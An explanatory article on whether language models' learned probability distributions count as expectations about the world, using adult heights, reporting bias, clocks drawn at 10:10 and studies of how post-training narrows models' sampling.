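# Comparing what AI models expect of the world with what people expect

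## What a learned distribution is, and in what sense it is an expectation

A generative model is a program that assigns probabilities to observations. An observation is one item of the kind the model was trained on, such as a sentence, an image or a video clip. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are generative models of text. The probabilities that a trained model assigns to possible observations, usually in some context, are its learned distribution. Some researchers treat this distribution as the model's picture of reality. If they are right, we can compare it with what people expect of the world.

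One question is enough to introduce the terms: how tall will the next adult you meet be?

### Three answers about height

*Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of 2,690 men and 3,307 women from a United States health survey conducted between August 2021 and August 2023. The men's average height was 175.1 cm and the women's was 161.2 cm. A distribution answers the question better than an average does, because the next adult may well be far from the average, and a distribution shows how probability is spread over all possible heights. Half of American men are between 170.0 and 180.1 cm tall, and one in twenty is taller than 187.2 cm.

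Height is continuous, so the chance that someone is exactly 175.2 cm tall, with no rounding, is zero. Statisticians therefore describe height with a density, which is probability per unit of height. A quarter of men are between 175.2 and 180.1 cm tall, a range of 4.9 cm, so the average density in that range is about 0.05 per centimetre. The same density is about 0.13 per inch, so a density value is meaningful only when its unit is given.

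Probabilities also depend on what one already knows. The chance of being taller than 175.2 cm is one half for a man and below 5% for a woman. If the next adult to come round the corner is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the chance is a little over a quarter. The figures for men and for women are conditional probabilities, and knowing the person's age would change them too, because the median American man in his twenties is 176.1 cm tall and the median man of 80 or more is 169.9 cm.

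Surprisal measures how unexpected an event is. It is the negative logarithm of the event's probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Meeting a man above the median height has a surprisal of 1 bit, meeting one above 187.2 cm has about 4.3 bits, and a certain event has 0.

A person's answer is harder to get. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked people to imagine a bag of paper slips with the heights of 10,000 British adults of one sex, and to call out random draws from it for five minutes. They fitted a bell curve to the heights that each of 20 people named. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was about 12 cm. The true figure is 7.0 cm for British men and 6.0 cm for women. These people got the general shape of the distribution right but made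 it nearly twice as wide, though some of the extra width may come from the task rather than their beliefs.

The nearest thing to a model's answer comes from an experiment in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026). Six language models each wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, for use by an image generator. They were told to draw the heights from a bell curve around 169 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, which happens to be close to the American figures for men and women together. The heights they gave averaged between 171.3 and 173.0 cm depending on the model, with standard deviations from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. This shows that the models failed to follow the stated distribution. It doesn't show that they expect nearly everybody to be the same height, because they might have given different heights without that instruction. To find out what they would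 have given, one has to look at the probabilities from which a model draws its words.

### How a language model gives probability to a text

A language model holds no table of heights. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a longer text is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

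The upright bar means "given". Take the opening "The man was" and some invented numbers. If the model gives "six" a probability of 0.02, then "feet" 0.6 once "six" is there, then "tall" 0.7, the continuation "six feet tall" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.0084. The surprisals of the three tokens are 5.6, 0.7 and 0.5 bits, and they add up to the 6.9 bits of the whole phrase. (The same height could also appear as "183 cm", so the probability of a height is a sum over wordings.)

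A standard technique called arithmetic coding turns any language model into a file compressor. The compressed text takes at most its surprisal plus two bits (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026, *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*), so texts the model expects make small files.

### Why training pulls the model towards its data

In training, a program takes texts from a large collection, computes the surprisal of each token that actually came next, and adjusts the model to lower it. The average surprisal of the data under the model is the cross-entropy. Writing D for the distribution of the data and M for the model's, Mazor and colleagues split it in two:

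cross-entropy(D, M) = entropy(D) + KL(D‖M)

The entropy of the data is the average surprisal that remains even for someone who knows the data's distribution, D, exactly, so no training can remove it. The KL divergence is the extra average surprisal from using the model's distribution, M, instead of D. It is never negative, and it is zero only when M and D are the same. Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy and the KL divergence, so it is smallest when M matches D.

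Suppose a toy collection consists of notes that answer one question, whether an adult is taller than 175.2 cm, and a quarter of the notes have "yes". The entropy is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 = 0.811 bits. Here is how models with different probabilities for "yes" would fare:

| Model's probability of "yes" | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence, data to model (bits) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
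| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.189 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.883 | 0.072 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.811 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.944 | 0.133 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.672 | 0.861 | 0.24 |

A model that gave "no" a probability of 1 would be right three times in four, but its loss would become infinite at the first "yes", because it had given that answer a probability of zero. This kind of training therefore rewards a model for matching its probabilities to the frequencies of the answers.

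The last column holds the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute differences between two distributions. For the model at 0.50 that is ½ × (|0.25 − 0.50| + |0.75 − 0.50|) = 0.25. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The models at 0.50 and 0.01 are about equally far from the data in total variation, but the KL divergence of the model at 0.01 is more than four times as large, because KL divergence heavily penalizes assigning very low probability to things that happen. KL divergence also depends on direction. Between the data and the model at 0.50, it is 0.189 bits in one direction and 0.208 in the other.

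Real models only approximate the target this result describes. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the loss of image models in these terms, and assumes that the match would become exact only with unlimited data, model size and computing power. The target is also the training data rather than the world. The same paper reports that when models trained on one photograph collection, YFCC100M, were tested on another, ImageNet, their loss fell towards a constant as the models grew. It interprets this constant as the entropy of ImageNet plus the KL divergence between the two collections. On that reading, even a perfect model of YFCC100M would predict ImageNet less well than a perfect model of ImageNet would.

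### The idea in its strongest form

In a world that contained only dogs and elephants, someone could record the species, weight and height of many animals and fit a joint distribution, which gives a probability (strictly, a density) to every combination of the three. From it, one could calculate which heights to expect for a given species, or how likely an animal of a given height and weight is to be an elephant. In a sense, this distribution is a model of that world, because it can be used to answer any question about which combinations to expect. The real world has far too many variables to tabulate this way, so any working system has to use a rough, compressed substitute.

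In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly propose understanding a language model as a predictive model of the world, meaning "a distribution over observations of the world given some conditional". The model observes the world through what they call a camera, which is the whole process by which events lead people to put text on the internet and developers then collect, filter and tokenise it. To predict what the camera will record, the model needs some representation of the things in front of the camera.

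A good predictor therefore uses a prompt as evidence about the world. It infers which states of the world would probably have produced the text, and continues accordingly. If a prompt mentions that a stranger ducked under a doorway, greater heights should become more probable in the sentences that follow, even though the text hasn't mentioned height. A predictor can also infer earlier events from later ones. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if we learn that we will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday.

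Hubinger and colleagues think that large models, at least, need to represent the world as well as imitate authors, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect this representation to be detailed close to the person writing and coarser further away, where extra detail would barely improve the predictions.

One can make a stronger claim than they do. A base model, which is trained only to predict its data, only samples from its learned distribution when run without adjustment, so any expectations it has about the world can affect its behaviour only through that distribution. Training penalised the distribution for every departure from a vast record of the world. The distribution also changes in response to new evidence, and it gives a probability for any observation that can be put into words. We credit people with expectations for doing much the same. On this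 view, the learned distribution is the model's notion of reality, and nothing further is required.

A language model can be conditioned on a text that says a man is 190 cm tall, but not on his actually being 190 cm tall. Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that models can be conditioned only on observations of this kind. The model's probabilities about height are therefore first of all probabilities about what people write, and people tend to mention heights they find striking. Researchers call the resulting gap between text and the world reporting bias. A language model might also be a loose collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens tend to follow which, or a simulator of human characters. Hubinger and colleagues list these alternatives and call their own description, that the model predicts observations of the world, only plausible for current models.

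### Base models and post-trained models

The chatbots most people use are post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The cross-entropy result does not apply to these models. For example, if raters accept "170 cm" as the height of a random adult, a model can get the highest score by giving that answer every time.

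The effect is easy to see where the right distribution is obvious. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studies how models choose among 30 integers. The base version of a model called OLMo-2-7B had a total variation distance of only 0.063 from an even spread. In another pair of models, the base version's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested OLMo-2 after each stage of post-training. The base model was already a poor sampler, with an average distance of 0.236 from the target distributions, and the distance rose with each stage, to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. The six models whose heights bunched so tightly in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues were all post-trained, so one would predict bunching whatever their base versions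 had learned about height.

There is also more reason to treat a base model's probabilities as expectations, because they tend to be better calibrated than a post-trained model's. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies calibration, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The paper argues that if only 60% were right, moving some probability to other answers would lower the training loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. It proves part of this argument and supports the rest with experiments. In these, base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated, and post-trained models were not. Base models also stopped being well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering.

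Base models again do better when the target is human behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that they predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained counterparts did in almost every direct comparison. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found them closer to the target distributions, mostly distributions of human responses, on every task it tested.

Some evidence points the other way. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real population distributions on 94 tasks. Every model did poorly, and within each family the post-trained model did at least as well as the base model. Part of the reason may be that base models respond poorly to questions. In *Spectrum Tuning*, they often put probability on invalid answers, and the comparison that favoured them excluded those answers. So the base model is the natural place to test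 whether a learned distribution is an expectation, but a poorly worded question can hide what it has learned.

### What a comparison needs

The three answers about height cannot yet be compared, because the survey measured Americans, the volunteers imagined Britons of one sex, and the models described people of either sex wearing coats. A comparison requires the same quantity, in the same unit, for the same population under the same conditions.

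The comparison also needs a way to measure people's and models' expectations that doesn't itself create the difference it reports. Calling out heights for five minutes may widen the distribution of a person's answers, and post-training may reduce a model's answers to a single height, without either change having much to do with how tall the person or the model expects people to be.

The comparison also needs a reason to treat the readings as expectations. Calibration gives some reason, because a calibrated model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. But a model could also match the frequency of "six feet tall" in its data by learning how people write about height, and its probabilities would then be expectations about sentences rather than about how tall adults are.

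## Choosing the quantity to compare

A language model assigns probabilities to texts and an image generator assigns them to pictures, but neither assigns probabilities to a quantity such as height. To get a distribution over heights from a language model, researchers have to choose a context, decide which texts report which height, and add up the probabilities of those texts. If they make different choices when measuring people's expectations, the two distributions can differ even where the model's expectations match people's.

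### What the question leaves open

The question "How tall is an adult?" doesn't specify a population, and the answer depends on the adults' sex, age and country. The model's probabilities will reflect a mix of the people its training texts describe after similar words, while a volunteer may think of colleagues and relatives. Naming the population to both the model and the volunteer is safer.

The surrounding words also affect which people are being described and why their height is mentioned, as in "The suspect was", "The goalkeeper is" and "The patient, a woman of 82, is". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the prompt as part of the experimental design, including the format of the evidence, the order of the fields and the permitted answers. The experimenter observes a distribution over verbal responses under that design. Fixing the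 unit also shifts the population, because a writer who uses feet and inches is more likely to be American than one who uses centimetres.

The choice of quantity also depends on whether the question is about the world or about what people say about it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains the difference with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a sentence about a toss will instead reflect how often people write "heads", which might be 75%. A system meant to guess correctly as often as possible should say "heads" every time, so its probability for heads is 1 rather than 0.6.

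Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it in its answer rather than read it off the token probabilities. That seems sensible for learning about the event itself, such as a coin toss, but the stated figure only partly measures what the model expects, because it is one more text drawn from the learned distribution and need not agree with the rest of that distribution.

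### One height in many wordings

A man's height can appear in a text as "180 cm", "1.80 m" or "five foot eleven". These wordings compete for probability, a problem known as surface-form competition. The remedy is to add them up. Write c for the context, w for a wording and φ(w) for the height that the wording reports. The probability of height h is then

P(h | c) = Σ P(w | c), summed over all wordings w with φ(w) = h

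Here are some invented probabilities for what follows "His height is":

| Form of the wording | About 180 cm | About 183 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Centimetres ("180 cm", "183 cm") | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Metres ("1.80 m", "1.83 m") | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Feet in words ("five foot eleven", "six foot") | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Feet in symbols (5'11", 6'0") | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Sum | 0.060 | 0.080 |

The sums make 183 cm a third more probable than 180 cm, whereas the centimetre wordings alone would make 180 cm two and a half times as probable as 183 cm. The sums still need one correction, because the sentence might continue with "an advantage in goal" and give no height. If all the continuations that state a height have a total probability of 0.8, the probability of 180 cm, given that some height follows, is 0.060 / 0.8 = 0.075.

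Multiplying the token probabilities of a wording can overstate its probability, because longer wordings may begin the same way. "Six foot two" begins with "six foot", so the product up to "foot" covers every height from six foot to six foot eleven. The probability of exactly six foot is that product multiplied by the probability that the height ends there.

The mapping φ is also less simple than the formula implies, because one wording can cover a range of values. For someone who rounds to the nearest inch, "five foot eleven" covers everything from 179.1 to 181.6 cm, and "1.8 m" may cover a range of ten centimetres. One can split the probability of such a wording among the heights it covers, or use bins wide enough that the rounding hardly matters, as long as the human answers go into the same bins. Vague wordings are harder to map. Wagner and Abend ask what "probably heads" should count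 towards, and I doubt there is a better answer for "fairly tall".

### How numbers distort the probabilities

Even a complete sum includes any errors in the model's probabilities for numbers. These errors are hard to check in English because nobody knows its true distribution. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a language whose distribution they controlled. Its only texts are the numbers from zero to two million, written out in words, such as "forty six thousand seven hundred and seven". They drew a tenth of the numbers from a chosen distribution, trained a small model (6.3 million parameters) on them from scratch, and compared the model's probabilities with those in the chosen distribution.

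The model learned several distributions well. Between the first and last checkpoints, its KL divergence from the truth fell by 98% when all numbers were equally likely, by 98% when the probability followed a wave that repeated every ten numbers, and by 93% when the probability rose steadily with the number. For a binomial distribution, a narrow bell shape around one million, it fell by only 70% and stayed large. Ranga and colleagues attribute this to KL divergence magnifying errors where probabilities are close to zero, and their plots show a good match around the peak.

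The failure came with a wave that repeated every three numbers, where the divergence rose by 6% and the model spread its probability about evenly. The last word of a number shows where it falls in a cycle of ten, but no word shows whether it is divisible by three. The experiment doesn't rule out that a much larger model might work that out. Heights are closer to the easy cases because their distribution is smooth. The main difficulty is that neighbouring heights sometimes begin with different words, as with "five foot eleven" and "six foot".

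A second distortion is more worrying for heights. Even when all numbers were equally likely, the model gave too much probability to the numbers from "one" to "ten" and to multiples of ten, and most of all to "one". These numbers often occur inside longer ones, as "one" does in "one hundred and nine", and the model partly carried that frequency over to cases where they stood alone.

If large models have the same bias, they will give too much probability to "six foot" as a complete height because it occurs inside "six foot two". But people also round their heights, which would produce the same peak. A useful check is to ask for heights in both feet and centimetres. Six foot is 182.9 cm, and real heights don't cluster there or at 180 cm. So if the probabilities peak at "six foot" in one system and at "180 cm" in the other, the peaks come from how people or models handle numbers. Distinguishing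 rounding from model bias would then require counting complete heights in the training texts.

Ranga and colleagues gave every word its own token, so their experiment didn't test the effect of how digits are split into tokens. In a real model, "180" may be a single token while "1.80" takes several. They cite a finding by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that models favour "heads", a single token, over "tails", which takes more than one, but they interpret it as a sign that "heads" is also more common in the training data. The finding therefore doesn't clearly show that the number of tokens matters in itself.

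### Reporting bias

Even if the sum is complete and the model's probabilities match its data perfectly, the result is a distribution over the heights people write down, and people don't write down heights at random.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed how much the frequency of events in text can differ from their frequency in the world. They used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time". For crashes, they could compare text with real frequencies. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million miles, yet the web texts mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

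One explanation for the bias in what people mention is that they leave out what a listener can take for granted and include what they think will interest someone. We say "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil". Rare things can also go unmentioned if they don't matter, which is why hardly anyone reports a scratch on their left arm. Brown hair is mentioned more often than red hair, though red hair is mentioned far more than its rarity would suggest. The bias also varies by genre, so no single factor could correct the counts.

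What people take for granted does leave traces in what they write. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A program that counts phrases misses these implications, but a model that learns to predict whole texts might learn them.

### Sizes collected from the web

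Before large language models, Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019), in *How Large Are Lions?*, tried to collect distributions of sizes directly. Their program searched billions of English web pages for measurements, using a simple grammar, and converted them to standard units. It recorded the nouns, adjectives and verbs near each measurement, either in the same sentence or within a few words, and discarded sentences with negations such as "not" and "without". All the masses found near "lion" formed the mass distribution for lions. The resource, Distribution over Quantities, covers ten dimensions, including mass, speed and price, and more than 350,000 of its entries are based on over 1,000 occurrences each.

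Elazar and colleagues tested the median for an object by widening it to a range between powers of ten and asking people whether this overlapped with the object's usual range. The median speed for cars, for example, was 99.7 km/h, which became 10 to 100 km/h. People agreed in 69% of cases, a low rate for such a generous test. For prices, annotators in India agreed in 58% of cases and annotators in the United States in 76%, so the score depended a good deal on who supplied the human answers.

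Many of the errors are systematic. Some numbers describe something other than the object. Books appear to have a speed, and alfalfa appears to weigh tons because people write about harvests. A sentence about annual peanut production adds 828,000 tons to the list of weights collected for peanuts. Other errors come from what people find worth writing about. The average temperature is 58.8 °C for Turkey and 57.7 °C for Libya, and the phrase "slowest car" appears with surprisingly high speeds. The monthly temperatures follow the seasons of the northern hemisphere, where most of the English pages come from.

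Elazar and colleagues nevertheless consider the resource quite resilient to reporting bias. That is fair for rankings, because comparing medians gave the right answer for 87.7% of pairs in a test of which object is larger. An exaggeration that affects both objects leaves their ranking intact but distorts the width and tails of their distributions. One needs the width and tails to judge how surprising a particular lion would be.

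### Do language models inherit the bias?

Colour is a convenient test because people agree on the colour of a banana but seldom mention it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that texts mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects with several. The frequencies of colour words in text were also a poorer guide to the actual colours of objects with one typical colour.

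*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) compared language models with human colour judgments for 521 objects. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana", and a small model, RoBERTa, also ranked green first for bananas. Choosing the colour that most often precedes an object's name in books gave the right answer for 36% of objects, and the small models from earlier work did about as well. The largest model, PaLM-540B, reached 65% after seeing five examples. For objects with a single typical colour, it reached 81%, compared with 44% for the book counts.

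The correlations show the change more clearly. With five examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.42 with the phrase counts from books and 0.25 with the human judgments. For the largest version, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.62, so it followed people's judgments more closely than the phrase counts.

This is good evidence that a model can overcome the crudest form of reporting bias, but the prompt matters. It began "It is known that most bananas have the color", which is about bananas in general, and Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how people use "most". The same model could give a high probability to "green" after "She bought a" and to "yellow" after "most bananas are", and be right both times. To find out what color the model expects bananas to be, researchers have to use the second kind of prompt.

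Making a model larger helps less when people almost never mention something. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied the captions that vision-language models learn from. They estimate that in LAION, a collection of billions of images with text, only 0.1% of captions actually describe where things are in relation to each other, and 1.7% actually count something. By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2%. On tests of counting, position, negation and time, open-source models scored on average 54 points below people, and neither larger models nor more data of the same kind looked likely to close the gap. Giving caption writers better instructions did help. The tests involved matching words to pictures, so they don't measure expectations directly, but the results are a reason to prefer quantities that people often state.

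### Clocks at ten past ten

Pictures also have a reporting bias. Clocks are a good example because the true distribution of their readings can be calculated without a survey. A running twelve-hour clock shows each of its 720 minute readings equally often, so each has a probability of about 0.14% and a surprisal of 9.5 bits.

*Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017) reports that watch advertisements have commonly shown 10:10 since the 1950s, and that the usual time in the 1920s and 1930s was 8:20. The paper gives no count of advertisements, but it found that people rated watches set to 10:10 as more pleasant than the same watches at 11:30 or 8:20.

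In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators for pictures of three identical clocks, without giving a time, and 72% of the dials showed 10:10. He counted any time from 10:06 to 10:14 as 10:10. A running clock is in that range for 9 of every 720 minutes, or 1.25% of the time. Together, the models drew times in the range 58 times as often, and the total variation distance between their distribution of times and a running clock's is at least 0.71.

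Some models depart from the pattern, and drawing 10:10 by default turns out to be separate from being unable to draw anything else:

| Model | Dials at 10:10, no time requested | Images with all three clocks right, times given in digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 |

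Seedream 5 Pro can draw any of the requested times but still draws 10:10 when the prompt doesn't specify one. Flux.2 Max drew 10:10 whatever time the prompt requested. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, found the same tendency with prompts that named many different times. 10:10 was the most frequent readable time for four models, with 48% for Flux.2 and 47% for Gemini Nano Banana. A low share of 10:10 doesn't show that a model's clocks are realistic, because the other readings could cluster around another time, and Cazzaniga's data wouldn't reveal this because all those readings were put in one class.

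Whether 10:10 is a false expectation depends on what is being predicted. It is badly wrong for the time on a running clock, but Cazzaniga's prompts asked for things like a product shot of three matching wristwatches, where 10:10 is what one should expect. He didn't test whether training photographs cause models to draw 10:10, though that is the obvious explanation. He also used commercial platforms that may process a prompt before the model receives it, so the pictures may not be plain samples from a learned distribution.

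An even spread is also the wrong standard for some other kinds of picture. *What Time Tells Us?* (2025) found that photographs with reliable times, drawn partly from social media, come far more often from the day than from the night. The times on clocks in the background of holiday snapshots are therefore distributed differently from those in advertisements or those on a running clock. To compare an image generator with people, researchers have to pick one of these distributions and ask both about it. "What time is it on the watch in this advertisement?" and "What time will the kitchen clock show when you next look at it?" have different right answers for people too.

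## Reading the expectation out of a language model

Researchers have four main ways to get a distribution over heights from a language model. They can read its token probabilities, draw many separate answers, ask it to describe the distribution, or predict the distribution from its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. These four methods can give very different results for the same model and question. The next section covers a fifth method, iterated learning, which comes from research on people.

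| Method | Access needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's weights, or a service that returns token probabilities | The learned distribution over answers in one context |
| Repeated answers | Permission to ask the same question hundreds of times | The same distribution, with sampling noise and the effects of settings and reasoning |
| Description | A few questions | What the model writes about the distribution |
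| Activation probe | The model's activations, and many sampled answers to train the probe on | A forecast of the answers the model would give |

### Token probabilities

We can give the model a context that stops just before the height, such as "The next American man to come round the corner has a height of". We then run the model on each wording that reports a height and combine the token probabilities into bins, such as 174 to 176 cm, using the sum over wordings from the previous section. The result has no sampling noise. Some services return only the most probable tokens at each step, which is enough to find the most probable height but not to measure the tails of the distribution.

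Models that reason before they answer complicate this. Write c for the context, h for a height and r for a possible piece of reasoning. Then

P(h | c) = Σ P(r | c) × P(h | c, r), summed over all r

The reasoning often contains a particular height by the time it ends. P(h | c, r) is then close to 1 for that height, even if other reasoning would have led to a different one. One solution is to turn reasoning off before reading token probabilities, as Gu, De and colleagues (2026) did in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. The other is to sample many complete responses.

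### Repeated answers

Researchers can estimate what a model expects by asking it the same question in several hundred separate conversations, sorting the answers into bins, and counting the unusable ones. The conversations have to be separate because earlier answers influence later ones. Gu and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro could see all its earlier random digits, it tended to move away from the most recent ones.

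The sampling settings also affect the output. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.6, the recommended setting for the Qwen3 models, turns a 70/30 split into 80/20. Other common settings discard improbable tokens. Samples follow the learned distribution only when the temperature is 1 and the settings that discard tokens are off.

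If the model answers without reasoning, its answers are draws from its token probabilities, so the two methods should agree apart from noise. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) checked this on two tasks with a small Llama model and found a close match. Such a match helps confirm the arithmetic, but it isn't further evidence of what the model expects.

Sampling noise can also look like error. If a perfect random generator draws 200 integers from 1 to 100, their expected total variation distance from an even spread is about 0.27, because 200 draws rarely cover 100 values evenly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) subtract the distance expected of a perfect sampler and report only the excess. Comparisons of a few hundred answers in narrow bins need the same correction.

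### Descriptions

A researcher can ask the model what percentage of American men fall into each height band, or ask it for a list of 20 heights that reflects the population. Neither request needs special access to the model. The answers can vary from call to call, so it helps to ask several times.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* treats the probability a model prints as a number and the probability it assigns to a phrase as different measurements. In its tests on text about financial markets, estimates based on phrase probabilities did better than the numbers printed by the same model.

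When models are asked for a list of 20 heights, they seem to compose the list as a whole rather than draw each height separately, so such lists should be treated as descriptions of a distribution, not samples from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* examined ten lists that GPT-4o wrote for each of five distributions. The values came in nearly the same order every time, with rank correlations above 0.96. For an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, the distance from the target over 200 listed values was 0.000, whereas a perfect sampler would average about 0.06.

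### Activation probes

A probe is a small network that predicts something from a larger network's activations. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained probes to predict how a model called Llama-2-7B would continue a series of numbers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a series and record the activations at the last token, from the last eight layers.
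2. Let the model continue the series 100 times and record the numbers it gives.
3. Repeat this for thousands of series, and train the probe to predict quantiles of the recorded numbers from the activations. (The 95% quantile is the value that 95% of the numbers fall below.)
4. Apply the probe to a new series, for which no sampling is needed.

The training uses a lopsided penalty. For the quantile τ, a prediction q and a recorded number y, the penalty is

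max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y))

For the 95% quantile, the penalty for a prediction that is too low is 19 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is smallest when 95% of the numbers fall below the prediction.

The probes worked well on series like those they were trained on. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's answers contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of them. The probes were less reliable on real data such as birth statistics, where the intervals contained 88.5% of the answers when the probe had trained on series from the same collections, 82.1% when the collections were new to it, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

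So activations at the end of the question already carry much information about the spread of possible answers. But Piskorz and colleagues trained the probes on the model's own answers, so the probes can only predict those answers. If post-training has narrowed the answers to a single height, an accurate probe will predict a single height. Training a probe on measured heights instead would show only that the activations contain information about height, not that the model uses it.

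### A model that can describe but not sample

Researchers can test whether sampling works at all by asking a model to sample from a distribution they have chosen. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* did this, mostly with GPT-4o at temperature 1 and 200 separate calls per task.

GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100. When the prompt excluded 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. It gave 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% when asked to flip a coin.

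Stating the distribution in the prompt didn't help. When the prompt asked for A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, all 200 answers were A. When the researchers swapped the percentages, all 200 were B. The instruction affected the answers only by selecting the more probable letter. The token odds of A against B were about 665 to one before the researchers added the percentages and about 2.5 million to one afterward, although the prompt asked for seven to three. Recovering a 70/30 split from the later odds would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

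The paper then compares ten prompts on five stated distributions. Eight asked for one answer per call. Of these, one told the model its past errors, one named the bias, one included 20 example draws and one gave a sampling algorithm to follow. The mean total variation distances from the targets for these eight prompts ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two prompts asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list or as probabilities, and reduced the distance to 0.03.

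The prompt behind the 0.03 result had already stated the distribution, so the model only had to restate it. A stronger test used 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and did not give the answers in the prompt. For the sampling method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, each described in the prompt by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The mean distance between these answers and the real survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the percentages for the whole population in one call. Matching the imaginary people to the actual respondents did not significantly change the sampling result (0.48).

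A distance of 0.46 is possible even if the model has learned public opinion accurately. Suppose 60% of every social group would answer yes and 40% no, and a model has learned this perfectly but always gives each simulated person the most common answer in their group. Every simulated person will say yes, and the distance from the truth will be 0.40. GPT-4o came close to this behaviour. When the researchers asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, 57% of the combinations of person and question they tried produced the same answer every time.

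### The effect of post-training

Comparing models before and after post-training gives the clearest evidence on the cause. The base versions of three models with seven or eight billion parameters had mean distances of 0.19 to 0.20 from stated distributions. Their post-trained versions had mean distances of 0.34 (Llama 3.1), 0.45 (Mistral) and 0.54 (Qwen2.5). OLMo-2's distance, as described earlier, rose steadily from 0.236 to 0.442 over three kinds of post-training: training on example responses, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

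Further training in itself doesn't seem to be the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra training tokens, but no instruction training, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original base model. The researchers also subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's and added varying amounts of the difference back to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. This is close to a controlled experiment on the cause, though only in fairly small models.

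Gu and colleagues also found that token probabilities were less even after post-training in the two models below. They asked the models for a random digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave every digit a probability between 5% and 14%, a total variation distance of 0.12 from an even spread. The post-trained version gave 66% to a single digit, and its distance was 0.77. For OLMo-3, the distance was 0.11 before post-training and 0.65 after.

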